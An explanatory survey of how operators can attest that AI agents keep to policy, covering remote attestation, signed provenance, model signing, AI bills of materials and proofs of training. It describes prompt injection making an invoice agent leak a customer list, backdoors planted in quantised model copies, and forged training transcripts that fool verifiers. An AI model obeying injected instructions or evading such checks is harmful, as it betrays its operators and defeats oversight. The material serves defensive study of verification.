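# Runtime attestation of AI agent policy compliance and the provenance data behind it

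## What does it mean to attest that an agent kept to its policy?

Runtime attestation of policy compliance is a group of methods that let the operator of an AI agent give outsiders signed evidence of what the agent ran on, which rules governed it and how it acted. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act. A policy is a stated set of rules on what the agent may do and which data and tools it may use. An attestation is a signed statement about a system's state or conduct that another party can check. The subject combines two older areas of computer security, remote attestation and provenance. Remote attestation lets one computer show another what software it has loaded, and provenance records where a program, dataset or model came from and how it changed.

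A company might use an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them to orders and sends payment instructions to the company's bank. Its policy has three rules: it may pay only registered suppliers, it may pay at most €5,000 per payment and €20,000 per day, and it must not let customer data leave the company. The company tells its bank, auditor and insurer that the agent follows these rules, but without attestation they have only the company's word for it.

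### Four questions in one claim

The company's claim rolls several questions together, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Which model and software ran?
2. Where did they come from?
3. Which policy was in force?
4. What did the agent do?

A provenance record documents where a model came from. For the invoice agent, it might be a list signed by the model's developer that names each file in the release and gives its digest, a short fixed-length value computed from the file. The list also helps establish what ran, because its digests are reference values that someone can compare with those of the files loaded on the company's server. Without that comparison, the record does not show what the server loaded. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a similar point about model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and test results.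 A card is a disclosure and gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

Provenance data cannot show what the agent did, because the record was complete before the agent started work. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes this distinction using in-toto and SLSA, two software supply chain frameworks that attest how a build process produced a program. A live agent, by contrast, acts on the world and may not act the same way twice. Knowing which program is running narrows down the likely behaviour of ordinary software, but it does so much less for agents, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. Thus, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

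Saying that a policy was "in force" can mean that the server loaded it or that some component consulted it before each payment. A digest can show only the first, that the server loaded the policy file with the €5,000 limit and not an altered one with €50,000. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) covers this easier case. In its simulation, a monitor compares the agent's model, its tools and a digest of its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) with approved values just before the model runs, and blocks the run if anything differs. These are plain comparisons within one process and produce no signed reports, so they may satisfy the operator but leave a bank with nothing to check.

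An outsider needs a complete record of the agent's actions to establish what it did. Four payments of €4,900 come to €19,600, which is within the daily limit. If the company deletes a fifth payment from the record, the remaining entries still show compliance. Signing the records does not solve this problem. Sokolov (2026) writes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that in every self-report "the witness is also the suspect". The signature on an action record proves that the record was signed with a key held by the agent's software. If someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the software will still produce well-formed records, correctly signed with the same key.

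### The cryptographic parts

A digest is the output of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one figure in the policy file changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Anyone can use the published key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly these bytes. The check covers authorship and integrity, but not whether the signed content is true.

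A Merkle tree condenses many records into one digest. Software hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root remains. Someone who holds the root can use about 20 digests along a payment's path to confirm that it is one of a million, without seeing the other payments. A transparency log is a public append-only record, usually built on such a tree, in which outsiders can detect if an entry is later changed or removed. The log's operator publishes signed roots, and watchers check that each new tree contains the old one unchanged. If the invoice company had to log every payment as it happened, it could not delete the fifth one a week later without being detected, though it could still fail to log that payment in the first place.

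A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects running code from other software on the machine, in many designs even from the operating system or the cloud provider's control software. The hardware also computes a digest of the software it loads, called a measurement, and signs a report containing it. How much a reader learns from the report depends on what they know about the software behind that digest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that if the code is proprietary, its owner can prove that it ran correctly without helping the verifier judge whether it deserves trust.

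A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. The invoice company could in principle prove that the day's payments total no more than €20,000 without disclosing any of them, but the proof would cover only the payments included in the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a similar gap for programs, where a proof that some code has a safety property gives no assurance that the agent at the other end of the connection is running that code.

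### From evidence to verdict

The agent literature has largely borrowed its vocabulary from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). It is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. This informational RFC defines roles and the messages between them, but leaves formats and protocols to others.

| Role | What it does | In the invoice case |
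|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, the signed claims about its own state | The server that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and signing keys | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The model's developer for the weights, the company for the policy file |
| Verifier | Compares evidence with reference values and issues a verdict | An independent attestation service |
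| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The bank |

The architecture allows one organisation to hold any combination of these roles. But if the invoice company also runs the verifier, the bank has to rely on the company's word again. In RFC 9334, an "appraisal policy" is a set of rules for judging evidence or for using the verdict, not the rules on what the agent may pay.

Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay a supplier €4,800, and the bank wants evidence first. The verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the bank passes it to the company's server. A measuring component there gathers its claims, which are digests of the model weights, the agent software and the policy file. It adds the nonce, signs them all together and returns the result to the bank. This component has to be isolated from the agent software so that the agent cannot forge evidence about itself.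 The bank does not need to understand the evidence and forwards it to the verifier without opening it.

The verifier then makes three checks. It uses the manufacturer's endorsement, typically a certificate for the chip's public key, to establish that the signature came from genuine hardware. It confirms that the nonce is the one it issued, which rules out a replay of old evidence. Finally, it compares each digest with its reference value. If everything matches, the verifier signs an attestation result, which may be a simple yes or a more detailed set of claims, and sends it to the bank. The bank applies its own rules to the result to decide whether to accept the payment instruction.

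RFC 9334 calls this arrangement the background-check model, after the employer who contacts a candidate's former employers. In the alternative passport model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to any relying party that asks. An agent that deals with six banks would then need one appraisal instead of six, though each bank would rely on an older result.

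Sokolov ran a small version of the exchange using a software emulator of a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements. The verifier accepted a good report with a fresh nonce, flagged a report after he changed the value representing the model file, and rejected an old report replayed under a new nonce. The checks worked together as designed, but a test on an emulator cannot show that real hardware would resist tampering. Working code also does not always include such checks. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in the nonce check of an open-source verifier.

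Even a sound verdict describes a past state. Birkholz and colleagues note that the attester's state may change immediately after it produces evidence, and that a nonce dates only the signing of the claims, which may have been measured earlier, at boot. The bank also learns only that an approved model, with approved software and the right policy file, asked for €4,800, and not what the agent had already paid that day through another bank or sent out by email.

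### From boot state to behaviour

Remote attestation started from the question of what a computer had booted. On a PC with a TPM, a first piece of trusted code hashes the firmware and the boot record, the boot loader hashes the operating system before starting it, and each result goes into the chip. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, give the rule by which the chip stores them. Software cannot simply overwrite the relevant registers, only extend them:

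$$u = \mathrm{hash}(v \,\|\, w)$$

Here $v$ is the old value, $w$ is the newly presented digest, $u$ is the new value, and the double bar joins the two inputs. The final value therefore depends on every component in the chain and the order in which they loaded. The TPM signs this value, and a remote party can use it to work out which software was in control in the early phases. A Linux component, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, continues the hashing after boot, covering files that the running system opens or executes.

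In 2004 two groups objected that this kind of attestation proves the wrong thing. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) observed that the remote party wants to know whether a program follows a security policy, but learns only which binary is running and must trust the vendor for the rest. "Cryptography is good at certifying entities", they wrote, but not at certifying behaviour. They also objected that the check happens only once, at the start of a session, and that no list of approved software can keep up with patches. Since users may apply any subset of a program's patches, a program with 20 independent patches has over a million possible binaries ($2^{20}$), each with its own digest.

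They proposed a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that runs portable code such as Java bytecode and controls its execution. The remote party still attests the virtual machine by its digest, but then asks it to check or enforce properties of the program inside. These properties might be that a class uses only a restricted interface for network connections, or that the program's state meets a condition at some point. Different programs can then pass the same test. Their prototype had two applications, a peer-to-peer protocol and a distributed-computing system.

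Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* was motivated by concerns about competition and privacy. A content provider that sees a customer's exact configuration can refuse anyone who runs Linux, and an attacker who sees it knows which weaknesses to target. They proposed that a trusted third party examine a configuration $S$ and sign a certificate that it provides a property $P$. The customer's machine then proves that its actual configuration matches one with a valid certificate for $P$. In one variant, the proof is zero-knowledge, so the other side learns $P$ and nothing about $S$. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, noted that both groups wanted attestation without disclosure of the detailed configuration but used different methods.

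Even with a certificate, someone still has to determine whether $S$ provides $P$. Sadeghi and Stüble left that evaluation outside their paper and conceded that even content providers could not formally specify the properties they wanted. A newly discovered bug can also make a certificate false, which brings back the problem of revocation. Five years later, *Property based attestation and trusted computing* (2009) sorted the proposals into those that derive a property, delegate the judgement or enforce the property, and still listed obstacles to practical use.

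Kil's 2008 dissertation, *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems*, called existing attestation methods static because they hash things that do not change, and introduced ReDAS, a system that attests to a program's changing state while it runs. ReDAS checks some properties that follow from how compilers build programs, such as that a function's return address must point to the instruction after the call. It also checks regularities in a program's global variables, which it learns from training runs. When a check fails, ReDAS immediately puts the evidence into the TPM so that an attacker who later takes over the operating system cannot suppress it. In tests on real applications, it raised no false alarms and slowed them by 8% on average. Kil assumed that the kernel was trustworthy at boot and that the attacker had no physical access, and did not claim to know the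 full set of properties worth checking.

### Why agents revived the question

Kil's properties catch an attacker who corrupts a program's memory, but an attacker can misdirect the invoice agent without doing that. He can send an invoice containing a hidden instruction to attach the customer list to the payment confirmation. If the agent obeys, every return address is still correct, the model's digest still matches and the policy file is intact. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models do not reliably separate instructions from the data they read. Thomas and colleagues remark that an operating system inside a TEE is as open to attacks through its input data as it would be outside, so a TEE does not help much here.

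Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this case the hijacked authorised agent and study it in shared scientific computing clusters. Such an agent has valid credentials and its user's full permissions, so it passes authentication and authorisation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) divides assurance between credentials, which prove identity, and attestation, which proves the integrity of what lies beneath that identity. The hijacked agent breaks the rules even though it passes both of these tests.

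Li and colleagues respond with a system called AEGIS, which performs what they call behavioural attestation. AEGIS turns the agent's task into a list of permitted files, network destinations, tools and data volumes. It monitors the agent's calls to the operating system, sends signed evidence of them to a verifier at short intervals and can suspend the job. The aim is recognisably that of Haldar and colleagues, although Li and colleagues present the concept as fundamentally new. The main change is where the check takes place. A virtual machine can analyse bytecode, but nobody can yet predict from a model's weights what it will do with an invoice, so the constraints have to be applied outside the model, to its actions.

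In the preprint's experiments, these constraints alone detected 75% of the attacks. Adding a list of known injection patterns raised detection to 100%, but only for attacks that produce such patterns. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and the preprint describes four classes of them. The invoice agent's three rules have a similar gap. If the agent pays €4,800 to a registered supplier who has sent a fraudulent invoice, it breaks none of the rules, so no attestation of compliance with them would reveal the fraud.

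By mid-2026 the IETF had received at least two drafts on evidence about agents. One, by Sokolov, is about joining action records to remote attestation. The other is about verifiable agent conversations, and its first author, Birkholz, is also the first author of RFC 9334. Neither draft is a standard, and no working group has adopted Sokolov's.

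## What records show where a model and its training data came from?

A verifier needs trusted reference values to check a model's digests against, and these come from provenance records. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) use a separate component to collect these values from vendors' signatures, lists of software components and manifests.

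The records build up over a model's life. A supplier describes the training data, a build service records how it produced the software, the developer signs the finished model, and the developer or someone else lists its components. An outsider can check some of this information by recomputing a digest, but has to trust the records' authors for the rest.

### Dataset records

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium that develops data and AI practices for business, has published standards for describing where a dataset came from. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. If an accounting firm sold old invoices as training data, the record could name the firm as the source, note under lineage that someone had removed the customers'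 names, and restrict the data to research. In *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025), the standards body OASIS Open announced a committee to develop formal standards from version 1.0.0 of the Alliance's standards.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, maintains a format for listing software components and their licences, and version 3.0 extends it to datasets. SPDX's *Dataset* profile requires each dataset to have exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence. The supplier declares a licence and the record's author concludes which one applies, so the two can differ.

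The publisher of such a record can sign it. If the record includes a digest of the dataset's files, a verifier can recompute the digest to confirm that it has the same files. The verifier cannot recompute the fields that matter most for legal and privacy questions, such as whether the accounting firm's customers agreed to the sale. The same limit applies to the training-data summaries that some laws require of developers.

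### Build records

A build record describes how source code became the program that people download. The in-toto framework defines a standard statement for this, with a statement type, one or more subjects, a predicate type and a predicate. A subject is a file's name and digest. The predicate contains the claim about that file, and software uses the predicate type to determine how to read it. The build service normally signs the statement.

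SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines one such predicate, which records who ran the build, from which source and with which settings. SLSA also grades build processes. Build level 1 requires only that provenance exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance, so a developer cannot write it by hand. Level 3 also isolates each build, so its scripts cannot access the signing key or other builds. The levels measure how hard the record is to forge, so a malicious program can still have level 3 provenance.

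For a model, the subject would be the weights file, and the predicate would list the training code and the dataset digests. A verifier can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing the results. Repeating a training run is usually too expensive, so proving a claim about training requires other methods.

### One signed statement, field by field

PyPI, the public index of Python packages, hosts a package for *TRACE*, a draft format for hardware-backed records of how an AI agent ran. The package's page shows a signed in-toto statement for each of its two files.

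The signatures come from Sigstore, a free signing service. Trail of Bits (2024), in *Attestations*, explains how it links a signature to an automated workflow instead of to a key that somebody has to guard for years. GitHub gives the running workflow a credential that identifies it. The workflow sends this credential to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, which issues a certificate that ties a short-lived key to the workflow's identity. The workflow signs with that key, and a transparency log records the signature. For the source archive of TRACE version 0.1.1, the page gives these values:

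| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Statement type | in-toto Statement, version 1 | Signed statement |
| Predicate type | PyPI publish attestation, version 1 | Signed statement |
| Subject name | agentrust_trace-0.1.1.tar.gz | Signed statement |
| Subject digest | b6f1cd96…16f9ef56 | Signed statement |
| Transparency entry | 1803839626 | Sigstore's log |
| Repository and commit | agentrust-io/trace-spec, ae152e8b… | Certificate |
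| Tag | v0.1.1 | Certificate |
| Access | private | Certificate |
| Token issuer | GitHub Actions | Certificate |
| Runner environment | github-hosted | Certificate |
| Publication workflow | publish.yml, at the same commit | Certificate |
| Trigger event | push | Certificate |

PyPI's signing code builds the short signed statement from the file's name, its digest and the predicate type. The details about the workflow come from the certificate. An outsider can download the archive, compute its SHA-256 digest and compare it with the one in the statement. They can also verify the signature with the public key in the certificate, confirm that Fulcio issued the certificate, and look up entry 1803839626 in the log. According to its *attestation internals* page, PyPI itself checks that the signing identity matches the project's Trusted Publisher, the workflow that the owner has authorised to upload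 files.

All of this establishes that publish.yml, at commit ae152e8b, uploaded exactly these bytes, but not that anyone built the archive from that commit. The predicate of a publish attestation is empty by definition, so it has no field for a builder or a source. In a GitHub discussion of the feature, the contributor webknjaz pointed out that the publishing step signs whatever the workflow uploads, even a file downloaded from somewhere else. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* distinguishes these attestations from SLSA provenance, which covers how a package was built. PyPI accepts both kinds, but the TRACE page shows only publish attestations, even though the format has a field for a SLSA level and its example record gives level 2.

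The "private" entry means that the repository was not public when the workflow signed, so an outsider at that time had the commit's identifier but could not read the code. In the same discussion, another contributor, woodruffw, called the meaning of a private attestation unclear. PyPI writes that publish attestations support confidence in a package's "integrity (but not necessarily trustworthiness)".

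### Model signatures

A model release is usually a directory containing several weight files, a tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces for the model) and configuration files. Signing each file separately would let an attacker combine validly signed files from different releases. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that prevents this. The signing program hashes every file, writes the digests into a manifest and signs the whole manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to change or repackage the model.

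The publisher can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or Sigstore. A verifier recomputes the digest of each file, compares it with the manifest and then checks the signature. With Sigstore, the verifier must also specify whose signature it expects. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's identity and the provider that confirms it, such as a company email address and the login service behind it. Without this check, a verifier would accept files that an attacker had altered and signed under his own name.

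For the invoice agent, the manifest provides the reference values for the weights but contains little information about their origin. If the publisher put a model card or dataset list in the directory, the signature covers it, but this shows only that the file has not changed since it was signed. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still described signed fields for the hardware used and the training data sources as future work.

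### Bills of materials for AI systems

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The two main formats are SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, both originally made for ordinary software. SPDX's AI profile has fields for a model's type, area of application, limitations and energy use, and its conformance rules require a concluded licence for each AI package. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 5962, includes SPDX's AI, dataset and build profiles.

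A person can write an AIBOM for a model using only public information. OWASP, a software security foundation, offers a generator that fills in a CycloneDX file from a model's page on Hugging Face, the dominant public hub for models and datasets. If someone unconnected to the model runs the generator and signs the result, the signature identifies that person rather than the model's developer. A verifier can check any digests in the AIBOM by recomputing them, but can't check the entries on limitations or intended use that way.

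In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran this generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The files scored an average of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 68.7. These scores overstate completeness, because 20 of the 100 points are for fields such as the format's name and version, which every generated file contains. Licences appeared in 73% of the files, datasets in 39% and a safety-risk assessment in 10%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

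Several fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 files, although model cards often discuss these subjects, so the generator may be failing to extract information that publishers provided. The share of models that list a dataset is easier to interpret because it varies with how carefully publishers document their work. Of the models that linked to a research paper, 65% listed a dataset, compared with 35% of the others.

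### Fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies

The invoice company may well run different files from the ones the developer signed. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so many users choose a quantised copy, which stores the weights in fewer bits and fits on cheaper hardware. None of the copy's weight files will match a digest in the developer's manifest.

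Every derived model has new weights and new digests, so its link to its parent is a separate claim, which the maker of the derived model has to sign. A merge combines the weights of several models through arithmetic on stored numbers, so an outsider who has the parents and the exact recipe can repeat it. A fine-tune is a model trained further on new data. To repeat it, an outsider would need the training data and would have to reproduce the training run. A distilled model learns from another model's outputs and need not share any weights with its parent, so comparing the files may not show the link.

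Quantisation ought to be the easiest case, because it involves no training and takes little computing power. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested how often outsiders can actually check it. They studied GGUF, a file format that people widely use to run models on their own machines, and describe a quantised file $Q$ as the output of a transformation:

$$Q = \mathcal{T}(W, \theta, C, M;\, E)$$

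$W$ stands for the full-precision weights and $\theta$ for the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets. $C$ is calibration data about which weights matter most, $M$ is the tokenizer and other non-weight parts, and $E$ is the environment, meaning the software version, compiler and processor type.

The person who makes the copy is usually not the developer. They can sign $Q$, but their signature will be valid even if they have planted a backdoor in the copy. Linking $Q$ to the signed weights requires running the transformation again and getting the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none of the 198 with weight files recorded all the inputs needed to do this. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but GGUF has no field for the build environment, and no model card fully described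 it. The result is therefore partly due to the format, and it does not mean that nobody can reproduce the files.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. From the model cards alone, they could not reproduce any of the files in the popular 4-bit format. The cards left out the precision of each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. A tiny difference in rounding can change the scale the quantiser uses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. With both details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. Fixing the compiler setting had no measurable effect on the model's quality, so recent releases are hard to reproduce mostly because publishers don't disclose enough.

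The calibration data is harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and a signed manifest containing the recipe, the environment, and the digests of the calibration file and the source weights.

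A verifier that accepts a near match instead of an exact one can miss tampering. Ordinary differences between environments can hide changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, and the statistical tests did not detect a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents words. Even an exact match does not help if the source weights are malicious. An attacker can design full-precision weights that become harmful only after quantisation, so a quantiser that works correctly will still produce a harmful copy.

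### How complete are the records on public hubs?

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parent and training datasets or leave those fields empty. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models in August 2025 for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), and only 7.1% of the records listed any training dataset. Every model has training data, so at least 92% of the records are incomplete.

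Researchers have studied licences in more depth than any other provenance field, partly because software can recognise licence texts automatically. Older work relied on people, such as the legal and AI experts who traced the sources and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 fine-tuning collections for *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023). Newer audits are automated and follow licences from datasets through models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that in 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions that the model's licence had imposed.

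The share of models without a licence depends on the sample. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counted 188,976 models without licence data and 128,157 with it, so 60% had none. Erfan and colleagues found a missing licence in only 27% of their files, perhaps because they left out models with 100 downloads or fewer. The fingerprinting study uses a classifier to predict the missing licences. These predictions may help researchers map the hub, but users can't learn from them what the rights holder has permitted.

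A dataset or model can also carry a licence label without including the text the licence requires. The permissive licences MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing* checked 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with these labels, and the full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Of the GitHub applications in the same audit, 74.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Most people who publish models evidently lack software developers' long-standing habit of putting a licence file in the repository.

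*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. The popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0 and appears in 1,656 applications. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three have share-alike terms, which require derived works to keep the same terms. In the fully labelled chains, share-alike terms were kept from dataset to application in only 4.7% of cases, while permissive licences were kept in 95.1%.

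These figures measure changes of label, which are not necessarily breaches. Courts are still deciding case by case when developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, so it is unclear whether a model inherits its dataset's licence. The study also covers only popular models that declare their training data, and nobody knows whether the other 93% of models would look better or worse. The study's most useful finding for repairing the records may be that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on an unlicensed dataset carried a definite licence. One of those datasets, a standard collection of labelled images called ImageNet-1K, reaches 1,709 applications.

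Tools for keeping records have improved since 2023, most visibly with the 2025 model signing format. The samples in these audits differ too much to show whether the records themselves have improved.

### How many models have a signature or an AIBOM?

Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models for 2025 or 2026. The latest evidence is a 2023 study, cited in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), that found a low signing rate on Hugging Face. Since then, NVIDIA has begun to sign every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue, NGC. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the signing format, reports that it has also integrated the format into Google's hub Kaggle, where a prototype signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing could quickly raise the number of signed models because model authors would not have to do anything.

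There is no count of how many publishers provide an AIBOM either. Erfan and colleagues generated all 97,940 AIBOMs in their study, so it shows only what an AIBOM would contain if publishers relied on the generator.

### A valid signature on a false statement

Better adoption would not prevent false records. *Don't Trust the Label* describes how Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence that the rights holders had not granted. If its publisher had signed it with Sigstore and attached a complete SPDX record, the digests would have matched, the certificate would have identified the publisher, and the log would have contained the entry. A verifier would have accepted the false licence, because a signature shows who signed a record and that it has not changed since, but not whether it is true. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal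 in 2023 over the source of the books.

A signature would still have tied the false licence to a particular publisher, who could not later have denied issuing it, and the log would have preserved the date. Similarly, the invoice company's bank can see who signed a list of training datasets, but it needs other evidence to find out whether the list is wrong.

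## Can a claim about how a model was trained be proved?

A list of training datasets rests on its author's word until someone connects those datasets to the numbers in the weights file. The developer's claim is that the weights $W$ result from running the training code $C$ on the dataset $D$. Training reaches $W$ through a long series of small steps:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; B_t)$$

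$W_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, and $B_t$ is the batch of examples for the next step. $L$ measures the model's error on that batch, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The full claim therefore also covers the starting weights $W_0$, the order of the batches and the settings.

Proving the claim also means proving that no other data was used. Suppose the accounting firm that sold its old invoices for research suspects, but can't prove, that the developer of the invoice agent's model used them anyway. The developer denies it and shows a list of other datasets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an easy way to cheat, in which the developer trains first on private data and then on the declared data. The list is then false because it omits the private data, even though the developer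 did train on the datasets it includes.

### Replaying parts of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they trained it. The trainer keeps a transcript containing the weights at every $k$th step (the checkpoints), the examples used in each step, digests of those examples, and the settings. The trainer encrypts the transcript for the verifier, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp, so that a thief cannot later claim to have published it first.

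The verifier starts with $W_0$. If the trainer says that it was random, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether the numbers fit the declared distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a transcript of its own. The verifier then picks some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the $k$ steps from the stored weights $W_t$, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the next stored checkpoint. A stretch passes if

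$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance.

The verifier needs this tolerance because honest replays rarely match exactly. Computers round their results, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this variation to software that picks the fastest way to run each operation on a given GPU, which can change the order of the additions.

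Replaying all of the training would take as much computation as the original run. Jia and colleagues' verifier therefore replays only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the data), assuming that forged stretches contain unusually large updates. Storage is also a burden, since 1,000 checkpoints of a 14 GB model would fill 14 TB.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal than proof-of-learning, called proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who want to spend less than the training cost. A developer who is hiding data might be willing to spend more, so proof-of-training-data requires a verifier to reject any false dataset that an attacker could feasibly produce.

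They add a test that is cheap enough to run on every segment of the transcript. It relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, they define memorisation as

$$\mathcal{M}(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

On average, this value peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. If someone has made up a checkpoint, the peak is missing. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text), and also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models. They caught transcripts with invented checkpoints by testing 1% of the examples, and estimated that their new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

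A verifier can find undisclosed data by replaying the training segment that used it, but not with the memorisation test, which requires having the data. When Choi and colleagues secretly added GitHub code amounting to 5% of a segment's data, the replayed weights differed from the reported ones by more than the usual noise.

However, the verifier has to replay a segment that contains the hidden data. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays 20 at random. The chance of missing the hidden data is about one in a million ($0.5^{20}$) if the developer put it in half of the segments, but about 82% if the developer put it in only ten. Large additions also cause a visible jump in the weights, which helps the verifier choose which segments to replay. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection, so their method cannot yet rule out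 copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

### Forged transcripts

The security argument in *Proof-of-Learning* was partly experimental, and Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) soon undermined it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, they forged transcripts for small image classifiers with very little computation. Their forger has the final weights of someone else's model, picks a starting point and places checkpoints along a straight line from that point to the final weights.

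In one version, the forger places the checkpoints less than $\delta$ apart and records a learning rate close to zero in the transcript. When the verifier replays the steps from one checkpoint to the next, the weights hardly change, so they end up within $\delta$ of the second checkpoint. The forger has done no training, and the data in the transcript can be random. In the other version, the forger exploits the rule that the verifier checks the largest updates. If the verifier checks five per epoch, the forger computes five large, genuine updates and invents the rest.

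One defence is to scale the tolerance to the size of the update, so that a near-zero update gets a near-zero tolerance. Fang and colleagues found that this caught every attack known at the time, but they could not show that it would catch new ones. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning optimises.

Unlike these forgeries, which invent checkpoints, data forging keeps the real checkpoints and misreports the training examples. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) observed that several checkpoints can fall within the verifier's tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model owner can use this tolerance to deny having used a record. For every batch that contains the record, the owner searches for a batch without it that changes the weights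 in almost the same way, and lists that batch in the transcript instead. The developer of the invoice agent's model could try this against the accounting firm.

Suliman and colleagues measured the noise in honest replays of training for several kinds of network and compared it with the errors that known forgeries leave. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets the tolerance by measuring real noise would reject them. They also studied whether two different batches can produce exactly the same update. Infinitely many such batches may exist if the examples can contain any real numbers, but image pixels must be whole numbers between 0 and 255, which makes a matching batch much harder to find. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

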